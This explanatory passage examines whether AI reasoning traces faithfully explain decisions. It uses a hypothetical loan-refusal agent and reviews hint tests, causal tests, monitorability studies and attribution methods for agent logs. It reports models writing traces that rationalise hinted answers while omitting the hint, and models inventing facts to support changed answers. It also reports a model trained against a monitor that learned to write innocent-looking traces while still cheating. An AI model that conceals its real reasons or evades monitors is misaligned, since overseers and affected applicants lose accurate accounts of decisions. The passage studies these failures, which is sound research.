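In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features of a model contributed to its output and found one of the clearest mismatches between a model's explanation and how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues recount that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, some features worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

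The model gave this account on request, after answering, so it is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a reasoning trace. In a second case, which did involve a trace, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The trace appeared to calculate an intermediate value of 0.8 and arrive at 4. Internally, the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4, which no reader could have established from the text alone.

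A method that takes fewer resources is to fit a simple formula, called a probe, that makes predictions from a model's internal numbers. Arcuschin and colleagues found that probes could partly detect a model's lean towards yes or no before it had written any reasoning. They cite a 2025 study by Cox that also used probes to predict models' answers. Cox then pushed models into changing their answers, and the models made up facts to support the new ones.

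Access to a model's internals doesn't always make its behaviour easier to explain. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether interpretability tools helped explain the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model. The tools did no better than reading the transcript alone, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning.

### Zaman and Srivastava's reply

Zaman and Srivastava replied to this work in December 2025. They reproduced the hint results on three small models: gemma-3-4b-it, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. For every hint and set of questions, about 80% or more of the traces failed. But they argue that a hint test measures whether a trace mentions one known influence, not whether it describes how the model reached the answer. A trace summarizes a very large computation in a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. Whether such a partial account still explains the answer is a separate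 dispute.

They gave the failed traces two more tests. In the first, they replaced the trace with three dots, and the trace passed if the answer changed, since this showed that the answer had depended on it. About 60% of the failed traces passed for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint on the science questions, and more than 20% passed in many other combinations. For gemma with the professor's hint on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, none of the 83 passed.

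In the second test, unlearning, the researchers trained the model until it was much less likely to produce one step of a trace, while checking that it still answered other questions as before. Then they asked the original question again without a trace. If the answer changed, the model had been using the content of that step. A trace passed if unlearning any one of its steps changed the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, more than half of the traces they could test passed in every combination. For gemma with the professor's hint, 34% passed on the science questions and again none on StrategyQA.

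These results show that many of the failed traces were connected to the answer, but not that they gave the real reasons for it. In the case of the language model whose loan decisions shifted with an applicant's religion, a trace that called her debt ratio insurmountable might have led directly to the refusal. It would then pass the dots test, even if the model judged the ratio insurmountable because of her religion. The unlearning test also works only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it covers the cases where the model least needed the trace.

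### Trying again until the hint appears

Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether a model that leaves out a hint once would mention it on another attempt. Each model answered every question 128 times. From these attempts they calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts acknowledges the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They averaged the result over the questions. If 64 attempts at a question switched and 4 of them acknowledged the hint, faithful@1 is 6% and faithful@16 is 69%.

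With the professor's hint, gemma's faithful@16 was close to 90%, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not metadata, as worth acknowledging, perhaps because they tend to defer to people. They interpret a hint that appears only after more attempts as a sign that the earlier traces were merely incomplete, and a hint that never appears as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

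The different starting rates could explain much of this pattern. On the science questions, the judge found an acknowledgement in 17% of gemma's traces with the professor's hint and in 0.4% with the metadata hint. If every attempt had these chances of containing an acknowledgement, at least one of 16 attempts would contain one 95% of the time with the professor's hint and 7% of the time with the metadata hint.

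Zaman and Srivastava concede that faithful@k can't show, for a single question, whether the hint shaped every attempt or the model was only occasionally faithful. They treat the steady rise in faithful@k as evidence against occasional faithfulness, but occasional faithfulness would also produce a rise, because faithful@k can never fall as k grows. Anthropic's finding that unfaithful traces were longer also casts some doubt, at least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, on Zaman and Srivastava's suggestion that tight length limits cause many of the omissions.

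A refused loan applicant gets one decision with one reasoning trace. If that trace omits what drove the decision, the chance that the agent would have mentioned it in 15 more runs does not help her.

### How a hint can work through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis is more convincing. It asks whether a hint changes the answer directly or by changing the trace, which then changes the answer. They used traces that did not mention the hint, and measured the probability p that the model gave to the hinted answer:

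- Direct effect: add the hint to the prompt but keep the trace from the unhinted run. The effect is p(hinted prompt, old trace) − p(old prompt, old trace).
- Indirect effect: keep the unhinted prompt but paste in the trace that the model wrote under the hint. The effect is p(old prompt, new trace) − p(old prompt, old trace).

Suppose the model initially gives the hinted answer a probability of 10%. If adding the hint alone raises it to 35%, the direct effect is 25 percentage points. If the new trace alone raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

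With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions. For Llama-3-8B, it was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints and smaller for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava explain the metadata result by saying that the metadata gives the model the answer, so the trace mostly serves to justify it.

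So these traces helped produce the decision, but the way they carried the hint's influence should worry anyone who reads traces to check decisions. Some traces written with a hint contained false facts. In another, the model stretched the phrase "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must be kept clear, and in one it left out options it had considered without the hint. A careful reader might notice a false fact but could not tell from the trace that a hint had caused it.

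These results come from small models, which limits how widely they apply, so Zaman and Srivastava repeated parts of the work on Llama-3.3-70B and on Qwen-3-32B, a 2025 reasoning model. The lowest failure rate on the hint test was 65%, for Qwen with the professor's hint. Up to 72% of Qwen's failed traces passed the dots test, and its faithful@k rose for every type of hint. But with metadata hints, Qwen's traces made the hinted answer less likely, so reasoning models may use their traces differently. Both models are still far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

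### How the judge changes the rate

A hint-test rate also depends on who decides that a trace acknowledges the hint. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 traces themselves and compared their labels with those of two language models. The accuracy figures they report imply these counts:

| Judge | Traces it credited with acknowledging the hint | Of these, credited by the researchers too | Implied failure rate |
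|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 16 | 16 | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b, used in the study | 14 | 5 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 95% |

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the failure rate was close to the researchers' own, mostly because the model's errors happened to cancel out. It missed 11 of the 16 traces they had credited and wrongly credited 9 others. GPT-4o made fewer errors, but its failure rate was further off because nearly all of its errors were in the same direction. An 11-point gap between two published failure rates could therefore come entirely from the choice of judge.

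Zaman and Srivastava checked their main results by repeating the dots and unlearning tests using only traces that contained no wording from the hint, and found much the same pattern. Traces wrongly credited with acknowledging the hint are a bigger problem for faithful@k, because one such mistake in 16 attempts is enough to count as success. The judge wrongly credited about one in ten of the traces that did not acknowledge the hint. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly credit at least one of 16 such traces more than 80% of the time. Most of the mistakes probably involved the professor's hint, because the judge credited hardly any traces when the other hints were used.

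The judge's task is simpler in some tests. In Arcuschin and colleagues' test, the judge mainly had to classify whether a trace supported yes or no. When they tried a second, stronger judge on responses from three models, the two judges agreed on 99.3% of them.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning trace in 55.4% of cases, only in its final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining 32% or so, it acknowledged the hint in both. About 88% of the traces therefore acknowledged the hint, a much more favourable result than Anthropic's 25% and 39%. Differences in judging may also help to explain the gap. The models and hints were different too, so the gap doesn't show that traces became more faithful between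 2025 and 2026.

The study's comparison of traces with final answers is more useful. More than half the time, someone who read only the final answer would have missed an acknowledgement in the trace. A lender that kept its agent's refusal letters but deleted the traces would lose that evidence.

### Attempts to make traces more faithful

Since rewarding correct answers stopped improving faithfulness in Anthropic's experiment, some researchers reward faithfulness more directly. Arcuschin and colleagues list several such methods, including one from 2024 that trains a model to give consistent answers with and without a biasing cue. Training on one kind of bias also reduced eight others. In another method, published in 2025, Turpin and colleagues train a model to mention the cues it exploits. This greatly reduced the number of unreported cues, but Zaman and Srivastava warn that the test cases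 closely resembled the training cases. A model could learn to mention cues involving professors and metadata but still not report that an applicant's religion influenced its answer.

Another approach makes the answer depend on the trace by design. *Lie to Me* describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which the model translates a question into a short computer program that other software runs, so the answer has to follow from what the model wrote. The loan agent's calculator provides the same guarantee for the agent's arithmetic, but not for its reading of the bank statements.

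### Reasoning that models do not write down

All the tests described so far start from a trace, and models are getting better at solving problems without one. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), examined monitorability, the degree to which people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. It measured this indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its trace contains.

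The first ability improved as models got better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. Later training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase the second. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. The earlier OpenAI study *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading traces could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs, but reported widespread worry that this advantage was fragile.

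Drawing on its tests of models before release, the British government institute UK AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

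The range of tasks that require a trace is shrinking, which weakens the hope that harder tasks will force models to write down what they rely on. Most of the loan agent's work is probably outside that range already. A leading model of 2026 can tell that 46% is more than 40% without a written step, and it can probably classify a £300 transfer as a debt without one too. The lender can still instruct it to write its reasons, but the model could have reached the same decision without them.

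## Arguments over whether a reasoning trace is an explanation

Researchers can agree on the test results and still disagree about whether a reasoning trace explains a decision, because they expect different things of an explanation. Suppose the lending agent wrote this trace before refusing the applicant:

1. Her take-home pay is £2,500 a month.
2. She pays £850 a month towards known debts.
3. She also sends £300 a month to a private individual, which is probably a loan repayment.
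4. Her repayments are therefore £1,150 a month, or 46% of her income.
5. The policy allows at most 40%, so the application fails.

The applicant could use this trace to get the refusal overturned. Whether it explains the refusal is a separate question.

### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace explains an answer only if it is faithful, and they set four conditions for that:

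- Causal relevance: each step has to make a difference. If the model would have refused the applicant even with step 3 changed to "this is a gift", step 3 was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion has to come from the reasoning. Suppose the file contained a note that another branch had refused her, and the model copied that verdict and wrote the five steps around it. The arithmetic would be correct, but the refusal would not depend on it.
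- Completeness: the trace has to include every factor that was critical to the decision. If her religion made the model readier to treat the transfer as a loan repayment, a trace that left out religion would fail.
- Soundness: the reasoning has to meet the proper standards, such as those of logic or law. Step 3 fails, because the agent goes on to treat a guess as a fact.

On one view, a reasoning trace only has to work as a simplified causal model to count as an explanation. The important factors must appear in it and affect one another as they do inside the language model, but it does not have to report every calculation.

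Soundness looks out of place in this list because a model can accurately report bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", but later call all four conditions jointly necessary. Taken literally, the second claim makes the five-step trace unfaithful because step 3 is a bad inference, even if that inference is exactly why the model refused the applicant. The trace would then fail as an explanation when she most needs one, after a refusal based on bad reasoning.

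They include soundness on the grounds that people learn more from a model whose decisions follow correct, recognisable steps. Soundness is desirable in a model, but it has no bearing on whether a report is accurate. The failures they describe, such as silent corrections and hidden shortcuts, all violate at least one of the other three conditions, so a definition without soundness would still rule them out.

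Tests of causal relevance have a different problem, which is that they can miss a reason when another reason would have led to the same decision. Suppose the applicant had also missed several recent payments, the policy refuses anyone who has, and the agent wrote down both reasons. Changing either reason alone would leave the refusal in place, so each would count as irrelevant, although each was enough to refuse her. Language models seem to have many backup routes of this kind. Barez and colleagues describe a "Hydra effect", in which a second route inside the model takes over when researchers block the first. In their example, a model still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after somebody deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". They conclude that the step had little effect, but it might have produced the answer in the original run, with another route taking over only after the deletion. A fairer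 test would change the reasons together as well as one at a time.

### What a trace may leave out

Every explanation leaves something out, so an omission alone can't show that a trace fails to explain. Zaman and Srivastava defend traces on these grounds. They argue that a language model runs many calculations in parallel and a trace can report only some of them. They therefore distinguish incomplete traces, which report part of what drove the answer, from unfaithful ones, which misreport it. In their view, a test that fails a trace for omitting a planted hint imposes the researchers' ranking of the factors on the model, so it tests plausibility instead of faithfulness.

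Barez and colleagues agree about the parallel calculations. They write that a model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer, use the eight times table and carry out the division all at once, while its trace describes a single method. They call a trace that omits a shortcut "lossy, not false", and consider it useful if somebody validates it. They consider a trace actively misleading when it gives reasons for an answer that the model took from a hint.

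Both sides therefore accept partial explanations and disagree about which omissions are harmless. Philosophers of science ask a similar question about idealisation, the deliberate use of false simplifications. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules. In many conditions that attraction makes little difference, and leaving it out lets a student see how pressure depends on volume. The philosopher Will Fleisher, whom Barez and colleagues cite, argued in 2022 that methods such as LIME can provide real understanding in the same way. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) makes a related reply to Rudin's claim that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. Sullivan argues that science has never required its models to be strictly true, so the task is to separate successful idealisations from deceptive explanations.

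This comparison only weakly supports treating traces as explanations. Physicists can ignore molecular attraction because they know under which conditions it hardly matters. In a hint test, the hint has changed the answer, so it is hard to call it negligible. A lender also cannot tell in advance for which applications a trace will omit something important.

Whether an omission matters also depends on the question. Suppose two applicants have the same debts and differ only in religion, and the model approves one and refuses the other. The refused applicant's debts may partly explain why the model refused her, since it might have approved her if they were much lower. But they can't explain why it treated the two applicants differently. A trace about debt could therefore help her decide what to change before she reapplies, but it wouldn't help a regulator investigating discrimination.

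Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a trace has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's answer. They acknowledge that a trace can meet this standard without mentioning the hint. Anyone who reads a long argument for option C can predict that the model will choose C, even if the argument omits the hint. A more demanding test would be whether the reader could predict the model's answer to a slightly different application.

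They also concede that their tests leave two possibilities open. The model may have followed several routes to its answer and reported one that did not involve the hint, which would be ordinary selectivity. Or it may have followed a single route that depended on the hint and left the hint out of the trace, in which case the trace would be missing the main cause of the answer.

### Computation or commentary

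Another defence of traces is that they are part of the reasoning, so they don't have to describe it. Some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate results and using them as input, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. The written steps then help cause the answer, and anyone who reads them is reading part of the computation. But on an easy problem, the model could have answered immediately, so its trace may be little more than commentary.

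Barez and colleagues accept much of this and conclude that people should judge faithfulness task by task. They cite Bowen Baker and colleagues, who found that traces could reveal when a model was cheating on its training tasks. But when the developers also rewarded the model for traces that looked acceptable to a monitor, it learned to write innocent-looking traces while still cheating.

A model may also need to write something before it answers, even if the content doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could first produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The extra tokens apparently gave them room for more calculation. In another experiment, models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. So even if a model fails without its trace, researchers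 have to check whether changing the meaning of the text changes the answer.

When the text of a reasoning trace does affect the model's answer, it explains only what comes after it. If the model needed to write "probably a loan repayment" in step 3 to arrive at 46%, then that step helped cause the refusal. The trace still doesn't show why the model wrote that instead of "probably a gift", which is what the applicant wants to know.

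This argument weakens the case for relying on reasoning traces in routine high-stakes decisions, because how much a decision matters to a person has little to do with how hard it is for a model. Losing unemployment benefit can leave a family unable to pay the rent, even if a model could apply the eligibility rule without writing out its reasoning. Lenders and benefits offices decide many similar cases under fixed rules, so the traces they would most like to rely on are probably closer to commentary on a decision than to a record of how the model reached it. Traces may be more informative in unusual cases, such as a patient with a long history and conflicting test results, where the model has to combine many findings.

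Barez and colleagues propose measuring which kinds of task have answers that depend on the trace. A lender could easily use the results as a warning about when to distrust traces. Producing them would take a lot of work, because researchers would have to run several causal tests on many traces for each task, and presumably repeat the tests for each new model.

Some people expect traces to become more faithful as models improve. Barez and colleagues reply that there is no clear evidence that larger models give more faithful explanations rather than just more plausible ones, and no evidence that training for better performance encourages faithfulness. The studies they cite are more mixed. In one, larger models gave more faithful explanations of their answers to ordinary questions. In another, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3,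 a non-reasoning model from the same company. A better objection is that models can increasingly work without a trace, so fewer traces are a necessary part of the computation.

### People misreport their reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced them. In their best-known example, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. The first hint test on reasoning traces also used position as the cue. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading of the stocking case, arguing that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be expected to reveal.

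Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, used evidence of this kind to argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. They support a right to explanation, but think that an AI system should have to give only the kind of reasons that people give. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three steps:

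1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore the worry is a mistake.

Premise 1 was easier to dispute in 2019, when many opaque systems produced a score without reasons. A language model can now produce reasons as fluently as any official.

Hill rejects premise 2, arguing that people's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are fairly similar from person to person, so others know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so their hidden processes could produce decisions that no person would make, including new and better-concealed forms of discrimination. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

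Hill is probably right that a lender knows more about how loan officers go wrong than about how a new model does. But unfamiliar faults are a reason to demand more testing, not necessarily more explanation. A lender can test a model on thousands of paired applications, which it can't do with an officer. If the model's hidden processes are as strange as Hill fears, sensible-sounding reasons would reveal little about them and, as Hill points out, could even disguise the danger.

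Barez and colleagues offer three other reasons for a higher standard. Investigators can check what people say against documents and other evidence, but many developers use traces without doing so. Training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to separate what it says from what it thinks, and people don't normally receive such training. Researchers may also inspect a model's internals, while nobody may inspect a person's thoughts without consent. The first reason is an argument for checking traces against evidence, which a lender could already do. The third is sound in principle, but they also report that the most detailed inspection methods do not yet scale to the largest models.

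A stronger reply to the double-standard argument is that an official's stated reason can have consequences. An applicant's lawyer can question the official, compare the answer with earlier decisions and ask a court to intervene, and the employer can discipline the official. Giving a reason may also change how the official decides in future. In experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking why. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. When they later chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended, so their reasons helped to predict the later choice even though they were false as reports of the first.

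An agent's stated reasons don't commit it to treating later cases the same way. It may write that regular transfers to individuals are probably loan repayments, then treat the next applicant's regular transfers as gifts. The loan officer can ask the agent why, but the answer is newly generated text and may be no more faithful than the trace. A lender could write the rule into its policy and apply it to everyone, but the commitment would then come from the lender, which can answer for it, rather than from the trace.

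Brand and Nannini reach a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. They argue that a duty binds two people only if both recognise its authority and could imagine changing places. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her application on its merits has to accept that the bank's employee could demand the same if their roles were reversed. An AI system can't take part in such a relationship, so Brand and Nannini think an explanation is valuable because it helps the employee consider the system's reasons and then adopt or reject them. They add that this works only if the explanation is truthful.

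People can give false explanations even when they are held responsible for them, as the Dutch tax authority's false denial showed. But the regulator could investigate that denial and impose a fine. Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should demand a full causal account from a machine when people can't give one either. But that doesn't mean a trace deserves the same weight as an official's stated reasons, because much of that weight comes from being able to question and punish the official.

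### A justification that can be checked

Perhaps courts and agencies don't need to know what caused a decision. When an appeal court reviews a sentence, it asks whether the facts are right, whether the law allows the sentence and whether the judge's reasons support it. Anyone can check these things without knowing what first inclined the judge towards that sentence. If the reasons in a trace pass the same checks, the trace seems to serve its purpose, regardless of what happened inside the model.

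Zerilli and colleagues defend a version of this view. They argue that explanations of automated decisions should work at the level of ordinary practical reasoning, and that details of a system's internals would usually be too long and technical to help. They also acknowledge that a judge may first settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it.

Barez and colleagues discuss a medical example that fits this view. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient's results, so the justification is useful even though it is unfaithful. They object that doctors may come to trust the model too much, and that a systematic fault in its copying could stay hidden until the model is used on a patient whose case only looks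 similar to the earlier ones.

A justification seems better able to replace a causal explanation when the decision-maker has little discretion. Under a strict 40% cap, a lender must refuse an applicant whose repayments really are 46% of her income. Checking the figures and the rule shows that the refusal was correct, even if something else caused the model's decision. In the actual case, the same check would expose the mistake, because step 3 lists a payment that the applicant can identify as a gift.

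A policy might instead tell the agent to weigh the applicant's debts against her general reliability. For many applicants, a good writer could justify either approval or refusal, so the stated reasons may pass every check and still not explain why the model refused. The applicant's religion or a planted cue could then decide the outcome, as happened in some of the experiments where traces justified opposite decisions on nearly identical applications. A justification is therefore least adequate for discretionary decisions, the kind lenders might most want a language model to make.

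EU data protection law and US credit law also limit this argument, because they require disclosure of the reasons actually applied. A lender could avoid part of the problem by treating the trace as a draft. If a loan officer checks each payment, considers the policy and independently decides to refuse, the officer's reasons are the ones the lender applied. This works only if the officer would have approved the application had the draft's reasons been bad, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that many people would have agreed with the draft anyway.

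### Hidden and summarised traces

All these arguments depend on somebody being able to read the trace. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it withheld the raw trace from users and showed them a summary written by a model. In 2025, Anthropic and Google also began giving users summaries in place of full traces for some of their leading models. DeepSeek, by contrast, showed users R1's full trace.

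Developers have some good reasons to hide traces. OpenAI wanted to protect its competitive position, but it also wanted to monitor the raw traces for signs of bad behaviour, which it argued would work only if it did not train them to please users. Baker and colleagues' result supports that concern. A company that shows every trace to its customers has a strong incentive to make the traces polite and reassuring, which could make them less useful as evidence. Developers may therefore prefer not to show loan applicants the traces that are most useful for monitoring.

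For the lender, however, a summary is weaker evidence than the full trace. It can omit or distort parts of the trace, which may already have omitted part of what drove the decision. For example, the five steps might become "the applicant's existing commitments exceed the policy limit", which is accurate but leaves out the £300. If a separate model writes the summary afterwards, the summary plays no part in producing the decision, so it is a post-hoc explanation even if the trace is not. Tests of how often full traces are faithful do not measure how often summaries are.

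A lender that receives only summaries of the reasoning trace can't give the full trace to an applicant or a court, and would depend on the model's developer to keep and release it. The lender can still instruct the agent to list, in its visible output, every payment it counted as a debt and why. This list may not describe how the model decided, but the loan officer and the applicant could both check it.

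## Experiments on explaining agents from their execution logs

A loan officer who doubts the agent's reasoning trace can check the execution log, but a log can have hundreds of entries, and someone has to find the ones that matter. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, mostly on agents that answer questions, serve customers or write code. None of the experiments below used a lending agent.

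### Why a score for each input is not enough

People usually want to know which step of a run went wrong, what evidence the agent acted on, or why it chose a particular tool. Input attribution scores do not show any of this directly.

Chaduvula and colleagues first tried attribution on a task that suits it. They trained two small models to sort online job postings into IT jobs and other jobs, then applied LIME and SHAP. The results were sensible, with "software" pushing a posting towards IT and "accounting" pushing it away. They also measured how stable the word rankings were under small disturbances, and found an average correlation of 0.86 for the simpler model and 0.61 for a small neural network. These scores don't measure whether the rankings are correct, since a method that always gave the same wrong ranking would score 1.

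If the lender scored everything the loan agent had read by its influence on the decision, the bank statements would probably rank near the top. They would for a correct refusal too, so the lender could not find the mistake from the scores. The lender could instead apply attribution to a single step, such as the calculator call. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that this can be informative, but only alongside a record of what the agent knew then and which other tools it could have used. Someone would also have to connect the scores for separate steps into an account of the whole run.

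### Checking whole runs for known faults

They instead checked each run against a rubric, a fixed list of faults. GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, read the log of each run and marked which of six faults had occurred. They did not give it the outcome of the run. The runs came from TAU-bench Airline, a test with 50 customer-service tasks such as rebooking a flight, and AssistantBench, a test with 33 tasks that require searching the web.

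On the airline tasks, the fault most closely linked to failure was poor state tracking, which means that the agent's picture of the situation no longer matched the facts. The loan agent had this fault once it had recorded a gift as a debt. The counts below are the only whole numbers that fit the published rates:

| Fault marked by GPT-5 | Success when marked | Success when not marked |
|---|---|---|
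| Poor state tracking | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 25 of 34 (73.5%) |
| Actions that did not fit the user's goal | 13 of 25 (52%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Departure from the plan | 4 of 8 (50%) | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| Failure to notice or recover from errors | 21 of 34 (62%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Wrong choice of tool | 9 of 14 (64%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

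The paper's headline result is that poor state tracking reduces the probability of success by 49%. This is a relative fall, from 73.5% to 37.5%, or 36 percentage points. If state tracking had no connection with success, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 3% of samples of this size. Because the paper examines six faults, the probability of finding at least one such gap by chance is higher than that.

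The counts add up to 31 successes, but the paper reports 28 successes and 22 failures for the same 50 tasks. The rates must therefore come from a different set of outcomes than the stated total, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The AssistantBench results are weaker still, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. GPT-5 marked a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither successful one, which Chaduvula and colleagues interpret as a sign that this mistake is decisive. But if the mistake were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither successful run was marked with it. GPT-5 also marked both successful runs as not fitting the user's goal.

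All these results are correlations, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge. Poor state tracking may make runs fail, or difficult tasks may cause both the poor tracking and the failures. On the airline tasks, runs with incorrect tool use succeeded more often than runs without it, perhaps because agents that attempted more also made more mistakes that they could fix. The researchers left human checks of GPT-5's marks to future work.

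They then returned to attribution, fitting a formula that predicted each airline run's success from its six marks and applying SHAP to the formula. Fit with the user's goal had the most influence on the predictions, followed by state tracking. This method shows which faults are associated with failure across many runs, but it cannot locate the mistake in any one of them. They did not apply attribution to the raw logs, so their conclusion that attribution cannot diagnose a failed run is based more on argument than on experiment.

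### Several defensible answers to "which step?"

An engineer who saw a mark for poor state tracking would know what kind of fault to look for in the loan agent's log, but not necessarily where it began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test of whether language models can find where a failure began. It used failed runs by teams of agents, and experts named one responsible agent and one decisive step for each run. Models did poorly at finding the step. On systems that software had assembled, random guessing picked the right step 19% of the time, and none of three ways of prompting GPT-4o did better.

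Part of the problem may be the assumption that each failure has a single decisive step. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 logs. For every step, they recorded whether it helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

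Engineers could disagree in the same way about the lending agent's mistake. One could blame the step where the agent read the £300 transfer as a debt. Another could argue that this guess did no harm until the agent sent £1,150 to the calculator without asking the applicant about the transfer. Both are right, but the first diagnosis suggests improving how the agent reads bank statements, while the second suggests a rule that sends unclear payments to a person.

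In and colleagues propose listing every step that any expert marked, ranked by how many experts agreed. They found that language models asked several times recovered many of the experts' different answers. Part of this better result presumably comes from having more right answers to find. For an applicant disputing a refusal, a list of all the doubtful steps is still more useful than a single step, because she may recognise a mistake in any of them.

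### Tracing one action back to its source

An auditor may also want to examine an action in a run that succeeded. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) sets the task of ranking the earlier parts of a run by how much they contributed to a given behaviour. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single ranking can't answer every question about an action. For example, if an airline agent cancels a reservation, a policy rule and the customer's confirmation explain why it was allowed to cancel, while a number in the customer's request explains why it cancelled that particular reservation.

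A3Bench is a set of 1,396 questions about specific actions by agents in simulated tasks. The answer to each question is the step where the relevant information first took effect and the later steps that carried it forward. A language model drafted the answers and people checked them.

Liu and colleagues also developed a method for answering such questions without access to the agent's own model:

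1. Software writes an alternative to the real action that leaves out the part in question. For a question about a figure, the alternative is to act without committing to that figure.
2. A small language model reads the log up to the action. The software calculates how strongly each word in the log affects the small model's preference for the real action over the alternative.
3. The software gives more weight to words related to the question, then ranks the steps.
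4. Three small models each produce a ranking. If all three put the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates.

On 1,041 questions that the researchers had not used to tune the method, it found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models they tested, scored 60.4% when asked directly. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%), and the averages hide large differences between kinds of question:

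| Question about the action | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy rule was it based on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The applicant is asking where the £1,150 came from, and the small models did worst on this kind of question. They often named a later use of a value instead of its origin. In one example, an agent found a customer's ZIP code in an old order at step 12, used it to change another order at step 17, and then used it to update her account. The small models traced the account update to step 17 instead of step 12. In the loan case, a model making the same mistake would trace the £1,150 to the calculator, when the auditor needs the step where the agent read the bank statements.

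Claude made a different kind of error on policy questions. In one run, an agent asked a customer to confirm his new address before changing it. When asked which rule this followed, Claude chose a general statement of what the agent could help with, while the small models chose the clause that required confirmation. A lender would do better to choose a method for each kind of question than to use the method with the higher average for all of them.

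Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the A3Bench questions as having another plausible source. Without the flagged questions, the small models scored 70.4% and Claude 67.9%. With all four kinds of question weighted equally, Claude was slightly ahead on this same set, by 66.4% to 65.0%.

Small models that were better at reproducing the agent's actions were not reliably better at finding the sources of those actions. This makes sense if the method finds text that would support the action, whichever model took it. Liu and colleagues state that they trace the basis of an action in the visible history, which they distinguish from its cause inside the agent's model.

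### Separating what the agent acted on from what the log supports

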